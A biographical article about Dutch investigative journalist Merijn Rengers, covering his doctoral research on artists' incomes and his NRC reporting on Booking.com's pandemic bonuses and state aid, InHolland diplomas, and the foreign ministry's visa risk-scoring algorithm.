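# Merijn Rengers, investigative journalist at NRC

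## From research on artists' incomes to investigative journalism

Merijn Rengers (Amsterdam, 1973) is a Dutch investigative journalist. Since 2015 he has worked for NRC, a national daily newspaper called NRC Handelsblad until 2022. He usually writes with colleagues. He and two of them reported on the state aid that the hotel website Booking.com took during the coronavirus pandemic and wrote a book about the company. He has also reported on how the Dutch foreign ministry scores visa applicants. Before joining NRC he spent twelve years at de Volkskrant, another national daily, and before that he was an economist who studied artists' incomes.

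Rengers' careers in research and journalism overlapped. According to the CV in his doctoral thesis, *Economic Lives of Artists* (Rengers, 2002), he became a freelance journalist in 1993, while studying economics and art history at the University of Amsterdam. His interests as a reporter were economics, sport and culture. He spent a semester at Berkeley in 1995 and graduated in 1996 with a master's thesis on the labour market for visual artists. That September he began a doctorate on the same subject at Utrecht University. He also taught at Erasmus University Rotterdam from 1998 to 2001. When he defended his doctoral thesis on 11 June 2002, he was working as a researcher in Rotterdam and still freelancing.

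The later dates come from a short biography in *Mid-november 2021* (2021), a book announcement by his publisher, Overamstel Uitgevers. If he moved directly to NRC after his twelve years at de Volkskrant, he joined de Volkskrant around 2003, within about a year of his doctorate. Neither the CV nor the biography includes his reason for choosing newspapers over the university.

### Two theories about artists' incomes

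Artists have more schooling than the average worker but earn less than other people with the same schooling, yet in many countries their number keeps growing. A few of them are among the best-paid people in the world. Economists have one theory for the low pay and another for the stars' high pay, and Rengers set out to test both. He compared artists with each other, whereas the classical economists had mostly compared them with other workers.

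The economist David Throsby formalized the work-preference theory of artists' low pay in 1994. In a standard economic model, people work for the income and would rather have free time. Throsby's artist wants to make art and takes other jobs only to pay for it. Since art alone seldom covers living costs, the artist teaches or does unrelated work until the income is enough to live on, and spends the remaining working time on art. Oddly, this implies that when the outside wage rises, the artist should work fewer hours in the outside job and more in the studio, because fewer hours now cover living costs. An artist who already works full time on art should not respond to a change in the arts wage. Adam Smith had part of the idea in 1776, when he argued that pleasant occupations pay badly because so many people want them.

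Winner-take-all theory is named after a 1995 book by Robert Frank and Philip Cook. They argued that in some markets people's earnings depend on how good they are relative to their rivals, so a small difference in talent can lead to an enormous difference in income. Buyers who cannot judge quality themselves look at an artist's track record, so early success brings more success, and careers that began close together diverge. Rengers traced this idea to Alfred Marshall, who in his *Principles of Economics* discussed the £10,000 that a singer named Mrs Billington was said to have earned in one season. Marshall doubted that any singer would earn much more so long as a human voice could reach only a limited number of people, a limit that technology has since removed.

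The thesis consists of five studies. Christopher Madden, Erik Plug and Olav Velthuis each co-wrote one of them.

| Who or what | Period | Size | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian artists in many disciplines | 1993 | 711 artists | Hours worked inside and outside the arts |
| Graduates of Dutch art colleges | 1994–1996, again in 2000 | 2,690, then 565 graduates | Hourly wage, media attention, own view of reputation |
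| Dutch visual artists who had applied for government support | 1993–1996 | 847 artists | Earnings from private buyers and from government |
| Dutch visual artists | 1980–1991 | 576 artists | Exhibitions |
| Sales in Dutch galleries | 1992–1998 | 11,869 works | Price |

Rengers stressed that most of this material already existed in surveys and government files. He wrote that artists were getting fed up with questionnaires, while arts funds, museums, auction houses and even pension funds kept records that hardly anyone had analysed.

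Work-preference theory was about half right. Australian artists with a better wage outside the arts did work fewer hours there and used the time for art, as Throsby's model predicts. But when art paid better, artists also spent fewer hours on it and settled into something like a normal working week. Rengers concluded that a grant does not automatically lead to more art, and that a government that wants more art should give the money to artists who earn less per hour from art than from their other work, since only they will predictably work longer in return. In the Dutch figures, the struggling artist with two kinds of job was fairly rare. Six years after graduation, about two thirds of the art-college graduates worked only in the cultural sector, and 13 percent combined work inside and outside it.

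The hardest test of winner-take-all theory came from data on the same graduates. Eighteen months after college they earned around €180 a month less than other graduates of higher vocational education, working fewer hours for about the same hourly wage. By the sixth year, wages, hours and incomes had all become more equal among the artists, mainly because more of them had found work, whereas Frank and Cook's theory predicted that the differences would widen. There were signs, however, that artistic success did become more unequal.

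This is decent evidence about early careers but weak evidence about stardom, so how much it counts against the theory is debatable. The second round of the survey reached only a fifth as many people as the first, and six years is a short part of a career. Rengers expected that studying a longer period would change the conclusions about how income is distributed.

Success did lead to more success within particular markets. Visual artists in the Netherlands earn money from private buyers and from the government, whose grants, commissions and purchases at the time made up more than 40 percent of the market's value. Artists who had received one of the large individual grants later did better with both the government and private buyers. Those who showed their work in several kinds of venue were more likely to exhibit elsewhere. Rengers concluded that winner-take-all theory explains inequality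 within separate segments of the art world but not among artists in general, partly because an artist who loses in one segment can do well in another.

Two other results recurred across the studies. Arts education made little or no difference to artists' careers, although more than 90 percent of Dutch visual artists had an arts degree. Rengers treated this result with caution because he could not measure talent, and artists who get by without a degree may simply be more gifted. Women did worse than men on every indicator, with gaps in earnings and prices of about 20 percent to about a third.

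### What a work of art costs

The study of gallery prices made the most use of government files. In *Determinants of Prices for Contemporary Art in Dutch Galleries, 1992–1998*, Rengers and Velthuis (2002) tried to explain why some works cost more than others. Earlier researchers had used auction results, which reflect resale prices. The Dutch government had figures on first sales because it gave private buyers interest-free loans for contemporary art, paying for the work and letting the buyer repay in monthly instalments. The files recorded the prices buyers actually paid, which are better evidence than list prices. They covered around a tenth of gallery sales, mostly in the middle of the market, since rich collectors had little use for the loan and the scheme usually excluded the cheapest galleries.

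Their main complaint about the earlier work was statistical. Suppose a researcher has the prices of 1,000 works by five men and five women. An ordinary regression treats these as 1,000 observations on the effect of the artist's sex, when there are really ten, and so it finds significant effects too easily. Rengers and Velthuis used a multilevel model, which counts works, artists and galleries separately. In simplified form it looks like this:

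Price = constant + A + B + C + e + u + v

A is the effect of the work's features, such as size, material and year of sale. B is the effect of the artist's features (age, sex, place of residence, recognition by government), and C is the effect of the gallery's features (location, age, type of art). The last three terms represent what remains unexplained about the work (e), the artist (u) and the gallery (v).

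Rengers included the study in his thesis, with the full estimates. The average work sold for €2,227. Size was by far the strongest predictor of price: a work one standard deviation larger than another cost about €630 more. A print cost nearly €2,000 less than a painting of the same size. Each extra year of the artist's age added €11. Artists living abroad charged about €525 more than those in the Dutch provinces, and artists in Amsterdam about €140 more. Works by women sold for 20 percent less in the raw data, and for €138 less after corrections for age, size and the other factors. To the authors' surprise, the large, prestigious government grants went together with prices about €165 lower.

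In a further version of the model, Rengers and Velthuis let the price of extra size vary between artists. They found that expensive artists also charged more for each additional centimetre. Rengers took this self-reinforcing advantage as support for winner-take-all theory.

An Amsterdam gallery address added around €180 to the price, though the estimate was shaky, and whether a gallery showed avant-garde or traditional work made no significant difference. Rengers and Velthuis concluded that artists' characteristics "largely" explain why some galleries are more expensive than others, but their own estimates support a weaker wording. Adding those characteristics to the model reduced the unexplained variation between galleries by 37 percent, a large share but less than half. All the features together accounted for a little over a quarter of the total variation in price. An earlier study of auction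 prices had explained 61 percent, but partly by using an artist's past prices as a predictor, which leaves those past prices unexplained.

Rengers also wrote about artists for non-academic readers. De Witte Raaf's author page *Merijn Rengers* lists two essays he wrote for the art journal. One is about visual artists' careers. The other, "De botte bijl" ("The blunt axe"), is about the unexpected effects of spending cuts in the cultural sector.

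### Newspaper work and prizes

Rengers has also written about public money as a reporter. Overamstel Uitgevers credits him with several journalism prizes, including two Tegels, one for stories about green subsidies and one for stories about diploma fraud. De Tegel ("the tile") is the main annual prize for Dutch journalism. Utrecht University calls it the most important one in the country in *Utrecht Data School and De Groene Amsterdammer win 'Tegel' award*, a notice about its own data school's win. The prize is fairly young. De Tegel reported 288 entries in a press release on the 2007 nominees, up from 213 for the first edition. The news site INCT reported winners in thirteen categories at a later ceremony, where the prize for news went to reporters from NRC and the broadcaster NOS for a joint investigation.

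The publisher's biography does not give the year, the newspaper or any co-authors for either of Rengers's Tegels. It also omits what the stories on green subsidies found or led to, so only their subject is on record.

The diploma stories are probably those that de Volkskrant published in 2010 about InHolland, a large college of higher vocational education. The subject fits, and so do the dates if Rengers worked at the newspaper without a break until 2015. But the parliamentary questions that followed cite the newspaper and the headline, not the reporters, so his byline and the articles' link to the prize are unconfirmed.

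The first article appeared on 10 July 2010 under the headline "Slechte scriptie, toch je bul" (roughly, "Bad thesis, degree anyway"). According to the newspaper, long-term students of Media & Entertainment Management at InHolland's Haarlem site had obtained their diplomas too easily through an alternative route to graduation.

Members of parliament reacted within three days. Beertema (2010), in *Vragen van het lid Beertema (PVV) aan de staatssecretaris*, put the number of students at about 250 and asked whether giving them a diploma when they had not passed under the applicable standard amounted to fraud. Van Dijk (2010), in *Vragen van het lid Jasper van Dijk (SP) aan de staatssecretaris*, asked whether the college had offered the route as an easy way to collect the "diploma bonus", the money a college received for each graduate. Two more members sent in questions, and the state secretary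 for education replied to all four on 28 July in a letter to the lower house, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Tweede Kamer, 2010). By then, one of the four had also asked about diplomas at a second college, after reports in other media.

De Volkskrant returned to the story on 30 October, reporting that InHolland had put teachers under pressure over diplomas after all. This led to another round of questions, recorded in *Vragen van het lid Van der Ham (D66) aan de staatssecretaris* (Van der Ham and Zijlstra, 2010). Van der Ham asked for a reaction to the teachers' statements on 2 November, and the state secretary answered ten days later.

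The Inspectie van het Onderwijs, the Dutch education inspectorate, had already started investigating shortened degree routes in the spring of 2010 and had just finished the preliminary work when the newspaper published its first article. But the article did draw attention to one programme in Haarlem, and the inspectorate's report has a separate appendix on irregularities there.

The official findings supported the newspaper's main point. The Inspectie van het Onderwijs concluded that InHolland had awarded diplomas unlawfully. It referred four programmes to the state secretary for financial sanctions and announced intensive supervision until the college had made all the required improvements. It also suggested that the state secretary ask the national accreditation body for advice on withdrawing the programmes' accreditation, but not before mid-2012, to give the college time to improve.

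The journalists' association VVOJ also awards De Loep ("the magnifying glass"), which its *Juryrapport de Loep 2025* (2026) describes as the prize for the best investigative journalism in the Netherlands and Flanders. In VVOJ's *Juryrapport 2021*, NRC had twelve nominations, more than any other outlet. The only prizes that Overamstel Uitgevers mentions by name for Rengers himself are his two Tegels, with no mention of a Loep.

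## Booking.com: the bonus story and the book

Booking.com is based in Amsterdam but belongs to an American company, Booking Holdings, and brings in about 90 percent of its parent's revenue. Rengers started reporting on it in the spring of 2020 with his NRC colleagues Stijn Bronzwaer, a technology journalist, and Joris Kooiman, a financial journalist. In 2021 the three revealed how the company had protected its executives' pay during the pandemic, and that November they published a book about its history.

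### Executive pay and wage support

NRC published the pay story on 27 May 2021. NL Times' *Booking.com gives €28m in bonuses to three top execs* (2021) gave the main figures in English. The three top executives of Booking Holdings received more than €28 million for 2020: nearly €20 million for the finance chief, David Goulden, €5.8 million for the chief executive, Glenn Fogel, and €2.8 million for the general counsel, Peter Millones. The €28 million was their total pay, though English-language news sites called it a bonus. During the pandemic, the company also took about €100 million in state aid, including €65 million from the Netherlands, and laid off thousands of employees.

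The Dutch aid came from NOW, a scheme under which the government paid part of the wages at companies that had lost turnover, so that they would keep their staff. The social affairs minister, Wouter Koolmees, told parliament in written answers that Booking could take the money and still pay bonuses because the first version of NOW did not ban them (Heinen, Aartsen and Koolmees, 2021, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). He said the government had designed and launched the scheme in three weeks in the spring of 2020, with only essential conditions, because more elaborate ones would have delayed the payments. From the second round onwards, NOW banned bonuses at companies that received an advance of more than €100,000.

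### What the rule change did

Booking's executives normally get most of their pay in performance share units. The company promises them a target number of shares, and three years later gives them between zero and twice that number, depending on its profits over the period. Before the pandemic, the 2018 award was on track to pay out twice the target and the 2019 award exactly the target. After the pandemic stopped travel, both were on track to pay out nothing.

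On 28 January 2021 the board fixed the outcome itself. It counted the years before the pandemic at the level expected at the time and the remaining years as zero:

2018 award: (2 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 1.33 times the target

2019 award: (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.33 times the target

The company disclosed the change a day later in Booking Holdings' *Form 8-K* (2021), a notice to the American stock market regulator. It explained the change again in Booking Holdings' *2021 Proxy Statement* (2021), for shareholders ahead of their meeting on 3 June. The change had been public for four months when NRC reported it alongside the Dutch wage support.

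The €28 million, however, seems to consist almost entirely of other awards. The board had dropped the performance shares planned for 2020 because it could not set sensible profit targets for the next three years. Instead, Fogel got $7 million and Millones $2.25 million in shares, on the sole condition that they stay with the company. Goulden got share awards with a nominal value of $17 million, tied to goals such as cutting the number of locations outside headquarters by at least 15 percent.

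Fogel's total pay for 2020 was $7.1 million, according to the travel news site Skift (2021), which is too little to include the older shares. The board's rule change had saved 11,851 of those shares for him, worth about $27.6 million at the share price of 31 March 2021. For all three executives together, the saved shares were worth about $45 million at that price, considerably more than the amount that caused the outcry.

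Booking's defence was mainly that it needed to keep its executives. Technology companies that had done well in the pandemic were trying to hire its people, and the board argued that its formula rewarded only the good years before the crisis. Fogel had also given up nearly all his salary for most of 2020 and took no cash bonus, the other two executives cut their salaries by 20 percent from June, and all three had declined their bonuses for 2019. But these share awards were supposed to depend on results, and under the new terms the executives would receive the shares "regardless of the Company's performance", provided they stayed.

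### From the motion to the repayment

Parliament debated the coronavirus support on 2 June. Van Kent, Aartsen and colleagues (2021) proposed a motion, *Motie van het lid Van Kent c.s*, stating that Booking had handled the NOW money wrongly and should repay at least the amount of the bonuses. Fifteen members signed the motion, which expressed an opinion but did not instruct the cabinet to act.

One member of parliament called the company "vultures", but Koolmees said he had no legal ground to demand the money back. DutchNews.nl's *No legal grounds to claw back Booking.com cash* (2021) reported that he did not understand why a company would pay bonuses after losing 70 percent of its turnover and dismissing 5,000 people, though he called this a personal observation. In Booking's defence, he said that it had probably used the subsidy to keep jobs at first, and that it was no longer receiving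 the subsidy when it cut 1,000 jobs in the Netherlands.

Two days later Booking promised to repay the state support. Rengers, Bronzwaer and Kooiman (2021) reported the decision for NRC in *Booking betaalt staatssteun terug na commotie om bonussen*. According to DutchNews.nl's *Booking.com to pay back €65m in Covid support following bonus outcry* (2021), the company said that it had followed the Dutch debate closely and took it very seriously. It added that repayment had always been an option, but one for calmer times. In a notice to American investors on the same day, Booking Holdings (2021) gave only the recovery of travel bookings in certain countries as its reason, and did not mention the bonuses or the debate.

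VVOJ's jury credited the repayment to public outrage over the three journalists' revelation. The jury was probably right, because the company promised the repayment eight days after the article and itself referred to the debate. But the recovery in bookings must have made it easier to give in.

The amounts in the press differ mostly because some cover the Dutch wage support and others cover aid from all governments.

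| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| €64 million | Dutch wage support | VVOJ |
| €65 million | Dutch wage support | NL Times |
| €69 million | Dutch wage support | DutchNews.nl, before the repayment |
| $78 million | Dutch wage support | Skift |
| About €100 million | Aid from all governments | NL Times |
| About $110 million | Aid to be returned to all governments | Booking Holdings |
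| About $140 million | Expected correction to the accounts, before tax | Booking Holdings |

At the time, $78 million was about €64 million, so the Dutch figures nearly agree. The company did not explain why the correction to its accounts was $30 million larger than the amount it would return. In its second-quarter results, Booking Holdings (2021) recorded a $137 million expense for returning the aid.

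### How the authors made the book

The investigation had started with an email. On 13 April 2020 two employees wrote to NRC that Booking was pushing people out, or making their work needlessly difficult in the hope that they would leave. Most of their colleagues were foreigners who did not know Dutch labour law well. Bronzwaer, Kooiman and Rengers (2021) recall in *De machine* that Booking announced it was accepting coronavirus support while the reporters were talking to employees. The angry reactions and the employees' stories led to a long profile in NRC in May 2020 and then to the book. The reporters admit that they had overlooked the company until then, although they had some economic expertise and could see its head office from the roof of their newsroom.

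Between August 2020 and September 2021 they interviewed more than 300 people, nearly all of them more than once. They obtained old mailboxes, internal presentations, legal documents and dozens of recordings of closed meetings. Many interviews were off the record, which let employees speak freely but means readers often cannot tell who made a claim.

Booking did not actively cooperate, but it did respond to the authors' questions about particular incidents, dates and amounts. *Inside Booking.com* (2025), the trade site Hospitality Today's summary of a later Skift feature about the book, describes this as fact-checking by Booking Holdings. That description is fair as long as it does not imply that the company agreed with the story.

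The harshest critic was Kees Koolen, who ran Booking.com from 2008 to 2011. He was interviewed for the 2020 profile, then messaged one of the authors to say the profile gave an extremely wrong picture of the company's culture. He was furious that NRC had described him as cooperating, and broke off contact. He later told the authors that the book could not be correct because he had not taken part, and that he had agreed on an *omertà* with a group of confidants. The founder, Geert-Jan Bruinsma, and two other important figures from the early years also refused to talk.

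As a result, the account of those years depends on other people's memories and on interviews Bruinsma gave elsewhere. This matters most for the question of who came up with Booking. In an older interview, Bruinsma stressed his own role. The book gives much of the credit to Jan Willem Smeenk, who had supervised his internship and who, over dinner in 1996, suggested combining hotel reservations with the internet. Smeenk is a main source for the account of that dinner, so the book's version is plausible but hard to confirm.

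### Experiments and search advertising

The authors wanted to know why a hotel website was hiring some of the world's best mathematicians and physicists. Much of their answer concerns software called the Experiment Tool. They describe it as one of Booking's best-kept secrets, which is a bit strong, since Booking had already described its system in a 2017 paper, *Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com*. The system was meant to let any employee test an idea, and it had a shared archive of earlier successes and failures. Skift's *An Oral History of Travel's Greatest Acquisition, Booking.com* also portrays the founders as technicians who knew very little about hotels but believed in data.

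The method is the A/B test, a comparison of two versions of a web page. *Experimentation @Booking.com 2.0* (Lentze, 2021) describes the steps. An employee starts with a hypothesis, for example that a certain message will persuade more visitors to book, and calculates how many visitors the test needs. For a fixed period, each visitor is then randomly shown either the existing page (the "base") or the changed one (the "variant"). If more people book on the variant, everyone gets it, and it becomes the base for the next test. If not, the employee drops the idea or tries again.

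One example from the book is the message that a hotel has "only X rooms left", which hurries people into booking. If 3,000 of 100,000 visitors book on a page without the message, and 3,100 of another 100,000 book on a page with it, the difference could easily be luck. By the usual statistical standards, a test needs about 460,000 visitors in each group to reliably detect such a small improvement, which gives large websites a big advantage. Such a test would not reveal that hotels, according to Hospitality Today, gamed the system by offering only some of their rooms through Booking, so that rooms seemed scarcer than they were. Agreements with competition authorities in the UK and the EU have since curbed these practices.

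Lentze cites an estimate that nine out of ten ideas fail, and Booking made up for this by running more than 1,000 tests at the same time. The book criticizes the effect this had on staff. Rewards depended on test results, and some employees inflated theirs to get promoted. Even honest testers would have produced some false successes. If a company tests 1,000 useless changes at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, about 25 will look like improvements by chance.

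The tests also made advertising more profitable. Koolen had introduced search marketing, in which Booking pays a search engine for each click on an advertisement and earns a commission from the hotel on each booking. If the commission is €20 and three out of every 100 people who click end up booking, each click is worth 60 cents. If better web pages raise the number to four, a click is worth 80 cents, and Booking can outbid its rivals for the best advertising spots. This brings in more visitors, which allows Booking to run more tests.

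Lentze's presentation included an analyst's estimate that the share of Booking's visitors who book was two to three times the industry average, partly because of the experiments. With equal commissions, Booking could then pay two to three times as much per click as a typical competitor.

### Conflicts at the top and an undisclosed breach

The book has six parts, each named after someone who shaped the company. Several of them left on bad terms. Darren Huston, who had thrown an extravagant party for nearly 4,000 employees in 2012, resigned as head of the parent company in 2016 after an affair with an employee of a sister company.

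Gillian Tans lost her position as chief executive of Booking.com in June 2019. Skift's *Booking Management Shakeup Leaves Gillian Tans Out as CEO of Flagship Unit* noted that the company gave no reason at the time, though Fogel mentioned closer collaboration between the group's brands. Employees later asked the NRC journalists to find out what had happened. According to Hospitality Today's summary of their account, the parent company was worried about slowing growth, a lethargic culture and too little cooperation with the sister brands. Booking's Amsterdam managers had guarded their independence and were reluctant to share data. According to the same summary, the company saved about $2.5 billion over a decade through a Dutch tax break for innovation. The summary's figures may be unreliable, since it also wrongly gives the pandemic aid as €100 billion.

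The revelation that drew the most attention abroad was about a data breach. In early 2016 a hacker broke into Booking's servers and stole details of thousands of hotel reservations in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, including customers' names and travel plans. Employees called the breach the "PIN-leak" because the hacker had stolen reservation PINs. After two months, and with help from American private investigators, Booking's security staff traced the hacker to a company that did work for American intelligence services. Security Boulevard's *Who is ‘Andrew’—the US Spy who Hacked Booking.com?* (2021) quotes from the report by Rengers, Bronzwaer and Kooiman.

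Booking asked the Dutch intelligence service AIVD for help but told neither its customers nor the AP, the Dutch data protection regulator. It defended this by citing legal advice from the firm Hogan Lovells, according to Computing's *Booking.com was breached by a hacker with links to US intelligence services*. The company said that the hacker had accessed no sensitive or financial information, and that it only had to notify people if there were "actual" adverse effects. But the law in force in 2016 required companies to inform people even if adverse consequences were only likely. Experts told NRC that Booking could not simply assume there were no such consequences, according to NL Times' *Hotel site Booking hid major hack tied to U.S. espionage* (2021).

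The evidence for Booking's silence is strong, since the company confirmed it, but the evidence for espionage is weaker. Rengers and his co-authors could not establish which agency was involved, and a man who works for an intelligence contractor is not necessarily acting on its orders. Espionage is plausible given the target, since Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013 a spying programme that tracked bookings at 350 expensive hotels. Some readers quoted by Security Boulevard were unimpressed, and one suspected the journalists of using the spy claim to promote their book.

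### Reception and the television series

The publisher calls the book "award-winning", and Lebowski Publishers' *De Machine* (2022) identifies the award as the VVOJ's 2022 De Loep. The authors are among the nominees in the VVOJ's report for 2021, which is probably the same round. The book was also shortlisted for the Brusseprijs, a Dutch prize for journalistic books. In Fonds BJP's *Juryrapport Brusseprijs 2022* (2022), the jury praised its many-sided picture of the company. Fonds BJP, a fund for journalism, had also helped pay for the book.

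An English e-book, *The Machine: Under the Spell of Booking.com*, followed in 2022. Lebowski announced the book by Bronzwaer, Rengers and Kooiman on 30 August and advertised it as the "never-before told story of Booking's rise, zenith and moral decay". It got little attention in the English-language press until 2025, when Skift published a long feature about it. In Skift's *Inside Booking.com*, Bronzwaer said everyone knew the website but nobody knew the people behind it.

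Hollands Licht, a production company that is part of Warner Bros., is working with the three authors to develop the story into a television drama, according to Overamstel Uitgevers' *Hidden history of Booking.com will be filmed*. See NL's *The Machine* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of Dutch productions, lists six episodes of 52 minutes in Dutch and English. The plot includes the fall of a chief executive and the toll on customer service staff. The makers expected to finish the series in early 2027.

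## Reporting on government algorithms and the Tax Administration

NRC has also investigated how the Dutch government uses data about individuals, but Rengers's part in that work is harder to establish than his part in the Booking story. In the main investigation, published in April 2023, NRC and the journalism collective Lighthouse Reports examined a system that the foreign ministry uses to sort visa applications. The NRC reporters were probably Rengers, Carola Houtekamer and Nalinee Maleeyakul, but their bylines are unconfirmed. Lighthouse Reports' own account, *Ethnic Profiling*, names no NRC reporters, and the parliamentary papers and English-language news stories credit only the newspaper. The findings can therefore be credited only to the two organisations.

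The evidence that Rengers worked on NRC's stories about the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration (Belastingdienst, here the Tax Administration) is even weaker. He has no known byline on any of them.

### How the ministry sorts visa applications

The visa system is called Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen (IOB), or "information-supported decision-making". The ministry has used it since 2015 for people who want to spend up to 90 days in the Schengen area, the European countries without border checks between them. According to Lighthouse Reports, it has profiled millions of applicants.

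IOB starts from data about the applicant, including nationality, gender and age, and uses risk profiles of groups the ministry regards as risky. One profile covered Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 who applied from Paramaribo, Suriname's capital. Another covered unmarried Nepalese men of about 35 to 40 seeking tourist visas. Officials said the profiles also drew on outside data about whether people of the same nationality had tried to apply for asylum.

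The result is a risk score. A high score automatically moves the application to an "intensive track", where officials may investigate at length and the applicant may wait months longer. Other applications go through the normal track. In both tracks an official makes the final decision.

In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the cabinet defended IOB by saying that it advises on how intensively to handle an application and does not automatically lead to a decision. It said the ministry had still classed IOB as a risk model, as a precaution, because an algorithm did steer the handling. According to the Algoritmeregister, the government's public register of algorithms, the ministry also compares final decisions with the system's advice to check that officials are not following it blindly.

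In this check, a high rate of agreement doesn't show that IOB's advice is good, because officials who simply follow it would also refuse most of the applications it flags.

### The data protection officer's warnings

In February 2023 Lighthouse Reports obtained unpublished documents about a dispute inside the ministry. The data protection officer, who checks that the ministry uses personal data lawfully, had been warning since at least 2021 that the system might discriminate. From mid-2022 he pressed the ministry to "immediately stop profiling visa applicants" partly by nationality and to stop treating them unequally on that basis. Dutch News' *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* identifies him as Niels Westerlaken.

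According to Lighthouse Reports, the documents suggest that the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, delayed a decision. Internal sources told the reporters that IOB was still running and still used nationality. In 2022, a report commissioned by the ministry had found structural racism in its internal culture, and Hoekstra had promised reform.

Officials argued that IOB helped to centralise the work and remove the bias of individual caseworkers. The reporters traced its introduction to a larger cost-cutting drive, which is compatible with the argument about centralisation. The argument about bias is plausible for applicants who would otherwise have met a prejudiced official. But a profile that singles out Surinamese men does so for every official who receives its advice, so it can replace many individual biases with a uniform one.

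The ministry also said that three experts had judged the use of nationality proportionate and not discriminatory. But the consultancy Privacy Management Partners said it could not tell whether the algorithm was biased without further statistical validation, according to *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (Dekker-Abdulaziz and Bruins Slot, 2024). The firm considered the process proper under European privacy law provided that there was no bias.

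*Risicoprofilering via nieuwe technologieën*, a position paper by Van der Linden, a lecturer in tax and technology, sets out the usual legal test for unequal treatment. The distinction must serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. An agency may consider a protected characteristic such as nationality only if it is relevant under the law the agency is enforcing, and a statistical correlation is not enough.

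The ministry can argue more convincingly than a benefits agency that nationality is relevant, because nationality already determines who needs a visa. But the visa requirement for Surinamese citizens does not by itself justify examining young Surinamese men more closely than other Surinamese applicants.

Deleting nationality from the system might not solve the problem either. Van der Linden uses invented data to show how a model can pick up someone's origin from other variables, such as the length of a surname or whether the person rents a home. In IOB's case, the place of application can stand in for nationality, since most people who apply for a visa in Paramaribo are presumably Surinamese. To find such effects, a tester needs data on the forbidden characteristic to check which other variables correlate with it.

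### Refusals in the two tracks

According to the ministry's own figures, it had refused 33 percent of applications in the intensive track as of March 2023, about nine times the 3.5 percent refusal rate in the normal track.

Lighthouse Reports presents the gap as a sign that a high score can have serious consequences. A defender of IOB could present it as a sign that the score works. The figures fit both readings, because the number of refusals depends on how many applications have something wrong with them and on how hard officials look. Leaving aside mistaken refusals:

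Refusal rate = share of applications with grounds for refusal × share of those that officials detect

Two invented extremes give exactly the same result:

| | Intensive track | Normal track |
|---|---|---|
| The score accounts for the whole gap, and officials look equally hard in both tracks | 33% have grounds × 100% detected = 33% | 3.5% have grounds × 100% detected = 3.5% |
| The score is worthless | 33% have grounds × 100% detected = 33% | 33% have grounds × 10.6% detected = 3.5% |

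In the second case, the flagged applicants are no different from other applicants, but officials examine them more closely. Officials may also refuse sound applications by mistake, because they give less benefit of the doubt to people they know the system has flagged as risky. The gap probably has several causes, but the two percentages are not enough to show how much each contributes.

An experiment could separate them. The ministry could send a random sample of all applications through the intensive track without telling officials the scores. If high-scoring applicants were refused far more often than low-scoring ones, the score would have some predictive value. To measure the effect of the intensive track, the ministry could also send a random part of the high-scoring applications through the normal track and compare their refusal rate with that of the other high-scoring applications.

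Even this would only measure how well IOB predicts officials' decisions. It is harder to determine whether those decisions are right. Records of visitors who overstayed or applied for asylum would help, but they cover only people who received a visa, and nobody can observe how the refused applicants would have behaved.

Selection and refusal are easily confused in the figures on Suriname. Dutch News reported that, according to Westerlaken, 17 percent of applications by Surinamese men went to the intensive track in 2022. Computable's *Minister Hoekstra op matje bij AP om algoritme* (2023) gave 17.4 percent for Surinamese applicants in the same year, against 5.5 percent in 2017. It used a Dutch word that means "designated", which looks like a slip for "refused". Hoekstra attributed the figure mainly to incomplete files, which would better explain a refusal rate. If 17.4 percent is the refusal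 rate, it had more than tripled in five years. Incomplete files may well explain part of that increase, but Hoekstra would need to show that they had become much more common or that officials had become stricter about them.

### The comparison with childcare benefits

Toeslagen, the Tax Administration's benefits division, had used a similar system with some of the safeguards that such an experiment needs. The division became notorious through the benefits scandal, in which the Tax Administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents receiving childcare benefit as fraudsters. Parents had to repay large sums, and many got into serious financial trouble.

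The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) describes the system, known as the risk classification model. From April 2013 to November 2019, it gave applications for rent and childcare benefit a monthly score between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.05. Staff checked by hand as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. The model learned from the results of earlier checks, which included some applications picked at random. Staff saw neither the score nor the reason an application had been selected.

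These features make it easier to distinguish good predictions from officials' suspicion, but they did not make the model fair. One of its indicators was Dutch nationality, and not having it raised an applicant's score. The AP found this discriminatory and unlawful because Toeslagen could have used less intrusive means. In this model, a second nationality did not change a Dutch applicant's score, although news reports sometimes say that dual nationality was a risk indicator.

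The indicator lost predictive value as the childcare model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, and Toeslagen removed the indicator from the model in October 2018. The ministry thought that better help for applicants, including in other languages, might have contributed. The correlation that had seemed to justify the distinction in 2013 had largely disappeared by 2018. A visa profile could become outdated in the same way, and if officials closely examine only the people who fit it, they will have few examples that could show them it is outdated.

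Selection also harmed applicants before anyone had made a decision. Toeslagen postponed payments on new applications, sometimes for several months, while staff checked them, which could cause financial difficulty. Visa applicants in the intensive track face a comparable problem, because a human official's approval may come too late for them to attend an event such as a family wedding.

### From the summons to the register

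NRC's article "Pas op met deze visumaanvraag" ("Watch out with this visa application") is dated 23 April 2023 in a memo from the Dutch foreign ministry. Dutch News reported the findings in English the next day in *NL uses potentially biased algorithm for visa applications* (2023). Kati Piri, a member of parliament, told the reporters that it was incredibly difficult to get a visa from countries such as Morocco and Suriname.

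About a week later the AP summoned Hoekstra to explain the system in person. A spokesman for the regulator said it had already spoken to Westerlaken several times and requested documents, and that the minister could not refuse the invitation. The foreign ministry confirmed only that the AP had asked for more information about whether the data processing was necessary and proportionate. The outcome of the summons is unclear.

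IOB was "secret" in that the public did not know about it, but the regulator, the AP, had heard of the objections to it through contact with Westerlaken before the summons. The ministry had also given versions of an explanatory note on IOB to the AP, the Netherlands Court of Audit and the European Commission before it sent the note to parliament.

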